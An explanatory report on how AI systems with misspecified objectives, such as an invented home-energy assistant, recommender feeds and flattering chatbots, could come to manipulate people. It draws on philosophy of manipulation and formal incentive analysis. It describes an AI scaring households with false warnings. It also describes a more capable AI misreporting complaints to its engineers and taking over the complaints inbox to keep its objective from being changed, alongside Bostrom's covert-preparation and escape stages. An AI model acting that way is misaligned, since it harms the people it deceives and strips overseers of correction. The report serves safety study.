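# How an AI embedded in everyday networks could manipulate people in pursuit of a misspecified objective

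## How an AI with no body or weapons could still cause harm

An AI system can affect people without doing anything in the physical world. Software already chooses the posts in social media feeds, answers questions, drafts emails and runs errands online, all of which has some effect on what its users believe, want and do. AI safety researchers, who study how AI systems might cause harm and how to prevent it, worry that a system might pursue a goal slightly different from the one its makers intended, and that changing people might turn out to be an effective way to reach it. The result would be manipulation that nobody had planned. The worry is mostly about embedded systems, meaning AI systems that people routinely encounter through services they already use.

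In an invented example, an electricity company puts an assistant into ten million homes, all of which heat with electricity. The assistant can switch appliances on and off and send messages to the household's phones. Demand peaks in the early evening, when everybody cooks, washes and charges the car at once, so the company's engineers score the assistant only on how little electricity each home uses between five and nine o'clock. They expect it to do things like delay the dishwasher until midnight.

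The assistant delays the dishwashers, which saves half a kilowatt-hour per home each evening. It also tries out messages. A polite reminder to run the dryer later saves very little, but a message hinting that the family is heading for a bill it can't pay, or that the heater might catch fire, leads one household in ten to turn the heating off. Each of those homes saves six kilowatt-hours, an average of 0.6 across all the homes, which is more than delaying the dishwashers saves. The electricity meter records only how much power is saved, not how, so the frightening messages score better and the assistant sends more of them, although nobody at the company wrote them or asked for them. A million households spend their winter evenings in the cold, some of them with a new baby or a frail grandparent.

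### The basic terms

The evening meter reading is the assistant's *objective*, the quantity that training or instructions push a system to make large or small. Other common objectives are clicks, star ratings and completed tasks. Having an objective does not imply having a mind. The Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an introductory page from a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, illustrates this with a heat-seeking missile. The simplest explanation of the missile's flight is that it has the goal of hitting its target, and it is dangerous to the person it is chasing even though it has no sense of purpose.

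A *misspecified objective* is one that a system can meet in ways its designers didn't want. The same page describes a passenger who tells a self-driving car to reach the airport as fast as possible. The car does exactly that, and the passenger arrives carsick, with helicopters in pursuit. The passenger notices the problem immediately, but in the energy example, the people who chose the objective see a line on a chart go down, as they had hoped, while the people who feel the cold are somewhere else.

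*Reinforcement learning* is training in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and comes to favour the actions that earned more. Suppose the assistant is rewarded for any fall in a home's meter reading, whatever the cause, and starts by sending the polite reminder to half the homes and the frightening message to the other half. The reminder saves 0.1 kilowatt-hours per home on average and the frightening message saves 0.6, so the overall average is 0.35. Because the frightening message earned more, training makes the assistant more likely to send it. Once nine messages in ten are frightening, the average saving is 0.55 kilowatt-hours, and the next round of training increases their share again.

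A *recommender system* is software that selects and orders the items a person sees. In his 2023 conference talk *AI And The Future Of Humanity*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari said that people produce the stories and videos on social media, and the AI only decides which ones each person sees, picking those that will get the most attention. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that a feed with such an objective can change its users as well as serve them. The part of the energy assistant that chooses which message each household gets does a similar job.

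The messages would come from a *language model*, an AI system trained to produce text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, as do most AI systems now called agents.

Harari uses the word *agent* for anything that makes decisions. In *Yuval Noah Harari* (Jiménez Barca, 2026), an interview with the Spanish newspaper El País, he says that a knife can't decide whether to cut salad or kill someone, and that nuclear energy doesn't choose between lighting a city and destroying one, though both can be dangerous. By that test, a social media feed is already an agent, since it decides what to show. AI developers usually use the word more narrowly, for a system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and communicating with people or other systems. The energy assistant as described so far is barely an agent in this sense. It would become one if the company also let it email landlords,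 book electricians and negotiate tariffs to lower the evening reading. The narrower sense is more useful here because a system that can plan a sequence of steps has more ways of influencing people than one that picks a single message at a time.

### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early and influential account of this idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more capable than people. One chapter lists six abilities that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, an AI could use social manipulation to escape human control, win support and encourage people to act as it wanted. An AI that lacked social skills at first but was very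 good at AI research might build them for itself.

Bostrom counted an ability as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeded the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. The energy assistant falls far short of this, since its messages are no cleverer than a decent advertising copywriter's.

Two years later, the Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* challenged the popular image of the killer robot. (*Our content*, the Institute's index of its publications, dates the essay to 7 August 2016.) Newspaper stories about dangerous AI tended to come with a picture of a red-eyed metal monster, which the Institute thought misleading because the AI would not have to be conscious, evil or a robot. To cause trouble, a superhuman intelligence with the wrong goals would need "no robotic body, merely an internet connection". It could outwit financial markets and manipulate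 political leaders. Even if robots were physically impossible to build, it could pay or manipulate large numbers of people who did not know what they were working toward. To explain why it would do this, the Institute compared humanity to an anthill on the site of a new hydroelectric dam, which the engineers would destroy without any ill will toward ants.

This version still assumes a machine that is both superintelligent and extremely rich, but Harari's doesn't. In the 2023 talk he described AI as gaining a mastery of language above the average human level, and argued that this was already dangerous because the institutions people live under consist of language. People created human rights, which are not in anyone's DNA, by telling stories and writing laws. More than 90 percent of money is electronic information passing between computers, and it has value because of what bankers and finance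 ministers say about it. He made the same argument about force at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, in a session transcribed in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). Engineers can make weapons and soldiers can use them, but building an army requires words to convince thousands of strangers to cooperate. For the same reason, he had said in 2023 that an AI with command of language would not need killer robots, since it could get humans to pull the trigger.

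Harari's evidence is weaker than his prose suggests. His main example of an AI moving someone to act is Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who publicly claimed in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA had become sentient. The case is striking because Lemoine gave up a well-paid job for a program he believed he was protecting. But he is only one person, and Harari offers no evidence that LaMDA's training had rewarded it for producing that effect.

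In a talk in Milan, published in October 2026, Yuval Noah Harari argued that an AI can be powerful even though, alone in a jungle, it couldn't mine iron or build an army of robots. The governance consultant Mark Neely (2026) summarises his reasoning in *Bureaucracy is AI's habitat (Yuval Noah Harari)*: intelligence always depends on its surroundings, and people have spent thousands of years building surroundings in which documents can achieve what would otherwise take force. A banker who can't use an axe can still clear a forest by moving paper through the financial system. Neely thinks Harari's larger forecasts, such as AI judges and AI theologians, are more elegant than well supported. But he accepts the narrower point that once an organisation connects a system's outputs to decisions, money and permissions, the system holds institutional power, whether or not anyone calls it an agent.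 In practical terms, he asks which decisions a system can already trigger without a human signature.

These accounts differ in how capable an AI must be to cause harm. From most to least demanding, Bostrom's AI must outclass civilisation, the Institute's must be superhuman, Harari's must be good with words, and Neely's needs only a connection to something important. The energy assistant is closest to Neely's, since it can reach ten million phones on any evening without anyone's approval. People dispute how much power such a connection brings. They also dispute the older assumption, criticised by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, that a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power.

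### Whose purpose the manipulation serves

Writing on this subject often fails to distinguish three situations that call for different evidence and remedies. In his 2023 talk, for example, Harari moves within a few minutes from AI tools that could mass-produce fake news stories for a presidential race, to bots that get to know people in conversation and tailor their messages to change those people's views, to machines that get humans to shoot one another.

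In the simplest case, people use AI to manipulate other people. If the electricity company's managers had ordered a campaign of frightening messages, the aim would have been theirs and the assistant would have been their tool. The law already addresses such conduct by managers.

The energy example as described above is a different case. The managers wanted dishwashers to run at midnight. The assistant frightened people because its objective rewarded the effects of fright, and it would have sent jokes if they had changed the meter reading more. No one was deliberately lying to the public. The assistant also had no goal beyond that night's reading, so changing its objective might well fix the problem.

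Changing the score might not be enough if a system manipulates people as part of a plan to gain power. A far more capable assistant might predict that the company will rewrite its objective as soon as the complaints come in. It could tell the engineers that the complaints are a billing error and persuade a sympathetic manager to give it control of the customer-service inbox, where the complaints arrive. Its objective would still be a lower meter reading, but it would now also be working to keep its position. *Superintelligence 8* lists a similar stage in Bostrom's takeover scenario, covert preparation, in which the AI makes a robust long-term plan, pretends to be nice and escapes human control if it has to.

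The boundaries between these categories are not firm. Suppose a manager at the electricity company finally reads the messages and is appalled, but leaves the assistant running because of the savings. The harm began as an accident of how the assistant was scored, but now a person has chosen it. An ill-chosen objective can also lead to a struggle for control. The Future of Life Institute distinguishes AI that somebody programs to do something devastating from AI that carries out a beneficial task in a destructive way. Its example of the second is a superintelligent system in charge of an ambitious climate engineering project, which wrecks ecosystems as a side effect and then treats human attempts to stop it as a threat.

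The distinction still matters for reading the evidence. An experiment in which researchers instruct a chatbot to change people's minds can show that AI-written messages persuade people, but not that a system would start sending such messages unprompted because they raised its score. A system that flatters users because they rate flattery highly need not have a plan to manipulate them.

### The argument in six premises

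The main concern about embedded systems is that their objectives can reward manipulation, which in its extreme form becomes the pursuit of power. The argument for this concern rests on six claims. In these claims, *influence* means any effect a system has on what people believe, want, feel or do, including the effect of a note truthfully telling a family that electricity is cheaper after nine.

1. A misspecified objective can reward a system for influencing people.
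2. Training, or a system's own planning, can discover that influencing people pays, and the system can come to act on it.
3. The influence works: it changes what people think or do by enough to matter.
4. A place in everyday networks gives the system reach.
5. Influence over people is enough, without a body or weapons, to cause large-scale harm.
6. Efforts to prevent, detect and correct the influence can fail.

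Someone can accept some of these premises and reject others. The first three would be enough to leave some bedrooms cold. The fourth is needed for the harm to spread from a few streets to a million homes, and the fifth for it to grow from a bad winter into something comparable to Bostrom's scenario. The sixth determines how long the harm lasts. The premises also differ in how much evidence they need. Three are claims only that something *can* happen, so one clear case is enough to establish each. It is harder to establish how often it happens in systems people use, and the size of the danger depends on that frequency.

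## What manipulation is, and whether a machine can do it

The word "influence" in the six claims covers both a truthful note about electricity prices and a false warning about a burning heater. Critics of embedded systems usually object to *manipulation*, which is, roughly, influence that bypasses or impairs a person's judgement. They don't object to *persuasion*, which is influence through reasons or information that a person can examine and reject. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation involves and whether anything without a mind can do it.

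### Three accounts of manipulation

Most philosophical accounts explain manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised March 2026).

The idea that manipulation bypasses reason fits subliminal advertising as people imagine it, where a message that flashes by too fast to notice makes somebody buy a Coke without a chance to think about it. Hardly any real influence works like that, so Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum have proposed a milder version, in which manipulation is hidden influence that the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Guilt trips are a problem for this view. The philosopher Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, discusses a father who thinks New York is dangerous and spends a weekend telling his daughter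 that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels terrible and cancels the trip, although nothing he did was hidden. Defining manipulation as all non-rational influence would include what the father did, but it would also include graphic pictures of what smoking does and a good suit worn to a job interview, both examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

On the trickery account, a manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an emotion that doesn't suit the situation, or attention fixed on something unimportant. The standard example is Shakespeare's Iago, who falsely convinces Othello that Desdemona is unfaithful and makes him jealous without reason. Emotional blackmail is harder to fit into this account. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, describes a terrible cook who tells his wife to eat what he has made or he will hurt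 himself. She may be right to believe him and to be alarmed.

Supporters of the trickery account also disagree about whether a state of mind counts as faulty by the manipulator's standard or by an objective one. A machine with no opinion about which beliefs are false can manipulate people only if the standard is objective.

The pressure account easily covers the blackmailing cook. In its classic case, from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a doctor makes it clear that a patient's refusal to take a drug will be upsetting. The patient remains unconvinced but takes the drug to stay on good terms with the doctor. Such pressure falls between persuasion and coercion, which leaves a person no acceptable alternative. But Iago can trick Othello without threatening him, and most philosophers who write about pressure accept that it is only one kind of manipulation.

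Some philosophers define manipulation as either trickery or pressure, but this doesn't explain what the two have in common. Robert Noggle, an early defender of the trickery account, argued in 2025 that both work by inducing a mistake. On his account, trickery produces a faulty state of mind, while pressure gets people to act against their own better judgement. Shlomo Cohen, also in 2025, gave up on an exact definition and identified manipulation by its resemblance to clear cases. Anne Barnhill has suggested that for practical purposes the definition matters less than finding the feature people object to and asking whether it is a problem. That is sensible advice for software, since almost every example so far involves a person with a plan.

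### Manipulation without a plan

Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, explain why most philosophers think a manipulator must have intentions. They borrow an imaginary case from the philosopher Marcia Baron, in which someone apologises for manipulating you but adds that they didn't mean to and hadn't realised they were doing it. The apology sounds odd because people normally take manipulation to be deliberate. If manipulation must be deliberate, and software has no intentions, then software can only be a tool that someone uses to manipulate people.

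Klenk's own view is that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator doesn't care whether their method helps the other person to see any reasons. To avoid manipulating someone, an influencer must use a method that does reveal reasons, and must be someone who would have chosen a different method if it hadn't. A school cafeteria manager who puts the salad at eye level, because pupils take whatever is there, fails these conditions even though the pupils eat better. So does a politician who cares nothing about the environment but gives voters excellent arguments for protecting it because those arguments win votes. Calling the politician a manipulator is the most disputable part of the account, since the voters have heard good arguments and can act on them.

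This account suits machines because it defines manipulation by something missing, whereas the other accounts tend to require a scheme. The energy assistant's score does not measure whether the household understands why it should use less power, so a sound argument and a scare score differently only if they save different amounts of power.

Klenk uses "negligence" as a technical term for failing his two conditions, which avoids the objection that only someone who could have taken care can be careless. He suggests that causal models of what the influencer would otherwise have done could help to identify negligence. The assistant doesn't need a conscience to be negligent in this sense, and if anyone has failed in a duty, it is the company.

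Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* makes a similar case by comparing an Instagram algorithm with a person whose appearance happens to make a man called Daniel want to go on a drinking spree. Daniel's reaction doesn't explain why the person looks that way. But the algorithm shows people extreme-right propaganda partly because they then watch more of it than they would rationally have chosen to. This is true even if no engineer wanted the algorithm to work this way.

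### Four features of manipulation by AI

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) focuses on manipulation that a system's designers did not intend, and describes it in terms of incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an *incentive* to influence people when changing them would improve its score. Researchers can check for this by drawing a diagram of what affects what and looking for a path from the system's actions, through the person, to the score. The energy assistant's diagram has such a path, because its message can frighten a household into turning off the heater, which lowers the reading. But a system may never discover the incentive, and so never act on it.

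*Intent* identifies the systems that reliably act on the incentive. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent when its behaviour makes sense as the result of reasoning or planning about an objective. If intent weren't required, an assistant that sent a single frightening message while trying things out at random would count as a manipulator, which seems too harsh. But requiring intent means researchers have to measure it, and they don't agree on how.

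*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. It isn't obvious what they must be unaware of. The households know they have an assistant, but they may not know that it learns from their meters, or that it picked tonight's message because of how last night's affected the neighbours. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. In their view, people who know about the influence are being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. The daughter who cancelled her trip to New York doesn't fit well into either group.

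Judging *harm* requires a comparison. Comparing people with how they would have changed without the system is fairer than comparing them with how they were before they used it, because people change anyway and often for the better, as when a news feed keeps them informed. For a social media feed, "without the system" could mean posts in random order, posts in chronological order, a competitor's feed or no platform at all. Choosing among these involves a value judgement, particularly if one of them would have made people more left-wing or more polarised.

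### A test for intent

Computer scientists have made some progress with intent by asking what a system would do if a certain outcome were already secured. The idea comes from *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018). *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) refined it and applied it to AI systems.

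The test is whether the system would still have preferred the same action if the outcome had been going to happen anyway. If so, the outcome was a side effect. If some other action would then have been at least as good, the outcome was part of the reason for acting. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if the money were coming anyway. He didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

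Put more formally, a system that took course A rather than course B intended an outcome if

expected score of A ≤ expected score of B, with the outcome held as it would be under A,

and if the same isn't true with fewer outcomes held fixed. The last condition keeps irrelevant side effects from slipping in alongside the real reasons.

The energy assistant's frightening message saves 0.6 kilowatt-hours per home, and its polite reminder saves 0.1. If the households were going to turn off their heating whichever message they got, the reminder would come with a saving of 0.7 and beat the frightening message, so by this test the assistant intends the heating to go off. If the households were going to be just as frightened either way, they would still turn off the heating and the reminder would again do better, so the assistant also intends the fear, as a means. If the bedrooms were going to be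 cold anyway, but with the heaters still using energy, the frightening message would keep its advantage, so the assistant doesn't intend to make the families cold.

Whether an agent intended an outcome can depend on which alternatives its action is compared with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a philanthropist who values schools and clinics equally and picks a programme that supports five schools and four clinics over one that supports two schools and five clinics. Compared with the other programme, the philanthropist seems to have intended only the schools, because if five schools were guaranteed either way, the other programme would have been better by one clinic. Compared with doing nothing, the philanthropist intended both. Doing nothing is a natural comparison for a philanthropist, but not for a feed, which always has to show something.

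Passing the test also doesn't make a system manipulative. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender system that scores one point whenever a viewer watches. It can show each viewer the comedy or drama they want, or it can show an addictive clip that anybody would watch. Either strategy earns a point every time, and compared with showing comedies to everyone, both count as intentionally getting people to watch. But the first strategy works by giving viewers what they want, while the second exploits a weakness.

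Applying the test to a real system is harder still, because it requires knowing what the system is trying to achieve and how it represents the world. Ward and colleagues offer a version based on behaviour alone, in which researchers arrange for the outcome to happen and see whether the system acts differently. They prove that the two versions agree for a system that always finds the best response to any change in its circumstances and never switches course without something to gain.

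Researchers tried a behavioural test of intention on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, and got mixed results. The test changes a prompt so that an outcome is already guaranteed, then checks whether the model's answer changes. When someone with a suspected heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the question mentioned that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin, which suggests that the purpose of the first answer was to get the person help. GPT-4 also agreed to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, this means GPT-4 had intended to teach someone to make explosives. More probably, the extra sentence drew attention to what the instructions were for, or made the model give more weight to avoiding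 harm. This is a weakness of the test, since changing a prompt to guarantee an outcome may change other things too.

The behavioural test for intent also has a problem with systems that have learned a habit. Ward and colleagues discuss a program trained on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the program kept running right, so it hadn't intended to get the coin. An energy assistant might likewise keep sending frightening messages to homes where the heating was already off. The test would find no intent, even though training had favoured those messages because they got people to turn the heating off. In such a case, it may make more sense to look for the purpose in the training process than in the finished system.

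None of this settles whether a machine has a mind or deserves blame. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that the law can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular purposes without granting it personhood or consciousness, and that this would keep people responsible. Carroll and colleagues also insist that describing a system as having intent doesn't excuse its designers.

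### A definition for experiments

Researchers need a working definition of manipulation to measure it, even though philosophers disagree about what it is. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines it as influencing someone's decisions by "deliberately circumventing or depreciating their capacity to reason". A system might do this by exploiting mental shortcuts and biases or by misrepresenting information. The definition combines bypassing reason with trickery and does not treat pressure as a separate form of manipulation.

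Akbulut and colleagues use "persuasion" for any influence directed at changing beliefs or behaviour, and treat manipulation as the harmful part of it. This report uses the word for something close to what they call rational persuasion, which relies on facts, sound reasons and openness about goals.

The researchers also separate two kinds of harm. Manipulation always involves *process harm*, even if the person ignores it, because it fails to respect their ability to decide. It involves *outcome harm* only if the person changes in a way that is bad for them. (The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, bans manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.) To study process harm, the researchers counted manipulative cues in what the model wrote.

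In the experiments, the researchers supplied the intent by giving the model a hidden goal, so the word "deliberately" in the definition raises no difficulty there. The definition is harder to apply to a system that nobody has instructed.

### Four cases

The energy assistant's frightening messages count as manipulation on most of these accounts. By any objective standard they trick people, because they produce false beliefs about bills and heaters and fear that doesn't match the facts. They are also careless in Klenk's sense. They don't bypass reason completely, since a family that turns off its heating to avoid a ruinous bill is reasoning well from false information. All four features that Carroll and colleagues describe are present, assuming households don't realise how the assistant chooses its messages.

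A feed that learns to show outrage is a less clear case of manipulation, because every post in it may be true and every user who gets angry may have good reason to. Any trick lies in the selection, which draws people's attention to whatever makes them angriest and away from things that matter more to them. Klenk's account and the argument about Instagram both apply easily, since the feed picks posts for their effect on viewing. But perhaps nobody planned this. In a chapter of *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, edited by Jongepier and Klenk, Massimiliano Cappuccio, Constantine Sandis and Austin Wyatt argue that manipulation by systems that maximise engagement emerges from the whole arrangement, much as collective action does, and that no individual's intentions explain it.

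Chatbots often learn from people's ratings of their answers, which gives them an incentive to win approval by whatever means work. One result is *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with people or flatter them because doing so earns high ratings. If a chatbot calls a hopeless business plan brilliant, the trickery account applies. If the plan is good and the praise is true, trickery no longer explains what is wrong, but Klenk's account still can if the chatbot would have been just as enthusiastic about a bad plan. Covertness explains little here, because many people know that a chatbot is flattering them and enjoy it.

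For the last case, suppose that the energy assistant stops frightening people. It tells a million households with electric cars that electricity costs half as much after nine. It shows them the tariff, works out what each would save and invites them to check the sum against their last bill. All of this is true. The households all set their chargers for nine o'clock. At seven kilowatts each, the cars add seven gigawatts of demand in the same minute, about the output of seven large nuclear reactors. The grid fails, even though the reading from five to nine is the lowest it has ever been.

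This message doesn't bypass anyone's reason, trick them or put them under pressure. One could object that it omits the strain on the grid, but including that might not change much, since no single family's car makes a noticeable difference. By the test for intent, the assistant intended the families to charge their cars later but didn't intend to cause a blackout. Akbulut and colleagues would probably class the message as rational persuasion if the assistant were open about its goal. They explicitly leave aside when rational persuasion does harm.

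Klenk's account is the exception. On it, the assistant is as much a manipulator as the politician with the excellent arguments, because it would have gone back to scaring people if that had lowered the reading further. But if the engineers add a filter that blocks every message that doesn't give people true reasons they can check, the assistant meets both of Klenk's conditions as he states them. It needn't care what becomes of the families either, since Klenk accepts that a marketer can put up an honest poster about a medicine without caring about the aims of everyone who reads it. Klenk might still object, because he also says that a persuader ultimately aims at reasoned change and no filter can supply that aim, but the grid fails whether or not the assistant counts as a manipulator.

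The argument in six premises therefore requires only influence that moves people toward results that the objective rewards but that the people who chose the objective would reject. This category is broader than manipulation on any of these accounts, so the argument doesn't depend on the influence being manipulative.

Some researchers class all intentional influence by an AI system as manipulation, which may be too broad. Carroll and colleagues give the counterexample of a system that chooses the order of maths exercises. It has an incentive to change what pupils believe, and would be useless otherwise. Almost any AI system that deals with people will influence them, and a definition that also covers good teaching is of little use in warning about danger.

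The maths tutor belongs in the category only if its influence works against its pupils. If its makers score it on what pupils understand a month later, it changes pupils in the ways they came for. If they score it on minutes of practice, it might learn to convince able children that they are bad at maths. The tutor has the same power over children's beliefs in both cases, so the worry comes from how it is scored.

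Manipulation still deserves separate attention, because it wrongs people even when it does no further damage, and because a scare can get people to do things that true reasons could not persuade them to do. But looking only for manipulation would miss the blackout. A careful reader could pick out a threat or a lie among the assistant's messages but would find nothing wrong with the one about cheap electricity. To see the problem, somebody would have to look at what a million households did next and judge that it was bad, which again raises the dispute over what to compare it with.

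## Why a misspecified objective can reward influencing people

In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell makes the best-known argument that an ordinary commercial objective can reward changing people. The software that chooses posts for a social media feed is usually designed to get as many clicks as possible. It can do this by learning what each user likes and showing them more of it, but Russell argues that it can get more clicks by changing users so that their clicks become easier to predict.

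The argument has five steps:

1. The feed's score rises when a user clicks on something.
2. A feed gets more clicks from a predictable user, because it wastes fewer posts on things that the user will ignore.
3. The posts a user sees now affect what the same user will click on later.
4. Some people are more predictable than others. Russell's example is people with extreme political views.
5. A feed can therefore raise its score by showing posts that make a user more predictable, even if those posts earn few clicks themselves.

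Making a user more predictable increases clicks when it helps the feed choose posts that the user will probably click on. A user who predictably clicks on nothing is worthless to the feed. Suppose that each evening a user is equally likely to be in the mood for football, cooking, travel or politics, and clicks only on posts that suit that mood. A feed that shows one post an evening and can't detect the mood gets a click one evening in four. If the user came to crave angry political posts nine evenings in ten, the feed could show only those and get a click nine evenings in ten. Suppose this change takes a month of extreme posts, during which the user clicks only one evening in ten. The feed loses four or five clicks over that month and makes up the loss within a week afterwards.

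Those numbers are invented, and the third and fourth steps are claims about real people that could be false or unimportant. Changing somebody's politics is hard, and a feed may gain far more by matching the tastes its users already have. It can also make people more predictable without changing what they want, for example by introducing them to a series whose next episode they will be keen to see. Only evidence from real feeds can show how large the effect is, and click counts alone are not enough because they don't distinguish clicks a feed got by serving its users from clicks it got by changing them.

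Russell treats the feed as one example of a general mistake. Engineers usually give a machine a fixed objective and let it find the best way to meet it. This is safe only if the objective includes everything that matters, and a count of clicks leaves out the effect on the user's mind.

### Reading incentives off a diagram

A *causal influence diagram* is a formal version of the diagrams that can reveal an incentive to influence people. An arrow from one thing to another means that the first directly affects the second. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses three kinds of node. A *decision node* is a choice the system makes, a *utility node* is a quantity that counts toward its score, and *chance nodes* are everything else, such as the weather or a user's opinions. An arrow into a decision node marks information the system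 has when it chooses.

The energy assistant's diagram has one decision node, tonight's action, which covers both the message and the appliance settings. Its utility node is the saving on the evening meter reading. The most important arrows are these:

- tonight's action → the household's beliefs → heating → evening saving
- tonight's action → dishwasher → evening saving
- outdoor temperature → heating
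- heating → bedroom temperature

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use diagrams like this to define an *instrumental control incentive*, which exists when controlling some variable is a means of raising the score. Take the system's best action, and suppose that one variable, X, behaved as if the system had done something else, while the action's other effects stayed the same. If the expected score changes, the system has an instrumental control incentive over X. More exactly, for every policy (rule for choosing actions) that achieves the best possible score, there is some alternative action d for which

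expected score, with X as it would be under d ≠ expected score,

where both expectations take into account what the system knows when it acts.

Suppose the assistant sends its frightening message, but the family believes only what it would have believed after the polite reminder. The family leaves the heating on and runs the dryer later, and the average saving falls from 0.6 kilowatt-hours to 0.1. The assistant therefore has an instrumental control incentive over the family's beliefs.

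We can tell whether a system could have such an incentive without knowing any of these numbers. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision *admits* an instrumental control incentive over a variable if and only if a directed path, meaning a chain of arrows that all point forward, runs from the decision through that variable to a utility node. Without such a path, the system has no such incentive, because either the decision can't change the variable or the variable can't change the score. For any diagram with such a path, they show that some choice of numbers creates the incentive.

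In the energy diagram, one path runs from tonight's action through the household's beliefs to the saving, so the diagram admits an incentive to control what families believe. Other paths run through the heating and the dishwasher, so it also admits incentives to control those, though the engineers had the dishwasher in mind. It admits no incentive to control outdoor temperature, because no arrow leads from the assistant's action to the weather, even though a heatwave would improve its score. The assistant can change bedroom temperature, but no arrow leads from that to the score, so it has no reason to make bedrooms cold or keep them warm.

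The weather example shows why the definition has to include what a system can do. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues used a broader notion, the *intervention incentive*, which covers anything a system would gain from controlling if it could. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, objected that by this standard a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it has no way to do so. Their narrower definition became the instrumental control incentive.

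A diagram admits an incentive if at least one set of numbers that fits it would create one, but the real numbers may not. For example, frightened families might turn off the heating and warm the kitchen with an open oven instead. If the oven uses exactly as much power as the heating did, frightening them gains nothing, although the diagram still contains the path. The diagram also doesn't measure the strength of an incentive, so paths worth 0.5 and 0.01 kilowatt-hours are drawn the same way. If the engineers wrongly assume that families ignore messages, they will leave out the arrow from action to beliefs and miss the incentive. The theorem covers only a single decision, but this is less restrictive than it seems, because that decision can be the choice of a policy for a whole winter.

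In the diagram, an honest note about cheap electricity and a lie about a burning heater follow the same path, through the household's beliefs. The diagram can therefore show an incentive to influence people, but not whether the influence would be good or bad.

Everitt and colleagues apply the theorem to the kind of feed Russell describes. Their diagram has a path from the choice of posts through the user's opinions to clicks. They suggest that a feed could use this path by showing posts that stir up strong emotions, if emotional users are easier to predict. They also show that the path disappears if the feed earns points for the clicks that a separate model predicts the original user would make, instead of for real clicks. The feed would then gain nothing by changing the user, provided that the model really predicts what the original user would click on and its data don't already contain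 the effects of earlier posts.

### When the person's standards change too

The energy assistant gets its score from a meter, whose reading doesn't depend on what the family thinks, but many systems get their scores from people, whose standards can change. A woman might ask her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and refuse any future request for junk food, then later tell it to forget all that and order a burger. The assistant may have contributed to her change of mind.

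Researchers in reinforcement learning usually describe a task as a *Markov decision process*. This consists of a set of situations, or states, a set of actions, a rule for how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and a reward function that gives every step a number. The reward function never changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. In their *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, the reward is

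R<sub>θ</sub>(s, a, s′),

the number that a person in cognitive state θ would give to action a when it turns situation s into situation s′. The cognitive state includes anything that affects the person's evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ as well as s, and so can change the standard that someone uses to judge them.

Their main example is about a man called Bob (not the one who burned down his garage). At each step, an AI system can either leave Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step; if it leaves him alone, he is his ordinary self. These are the rewards he would give:

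| | Leave Bob alone | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | +100 |

Ordinary Bob hates the idea of seeing conspiracy theories, even if he came to like them, while Converted Bob thinks he should always see them, even if he lost interest.

Suppose the system adds up Bob's reactions as he has them. The better course then depends on the system's *horizon*, the number of future steps of reward it takes into account. Ordinary Bob gives −100 at the first step of the conversion, and converted Bob gives +100 at every step after that.

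| Horizon | Leave Bob alone throughout | Convert Bob and keep him converted |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

Over H steps, leaving Bob alone earns 10H and converting him earns 100H − 200, so converting him is better whenever H is at least three. Leaving him alone earns more over one or two steps, although an appendix table in the same paper lists conversion as the best course at every horizon. The system doesn't need to dislike Bob or care about conspiracy theories for conversion to earn more. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks have roughly this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

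Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases in which a person has two possible reward functions and the system can permanently switch the person from the first to the second. If the long-run average reward after the switch is higher than the best average without it, then every optimal policy makes the switch when the horizon is long enough. This is because the reward lost in changing the person is fixed, while the reward gained afterward grows with the horizon.

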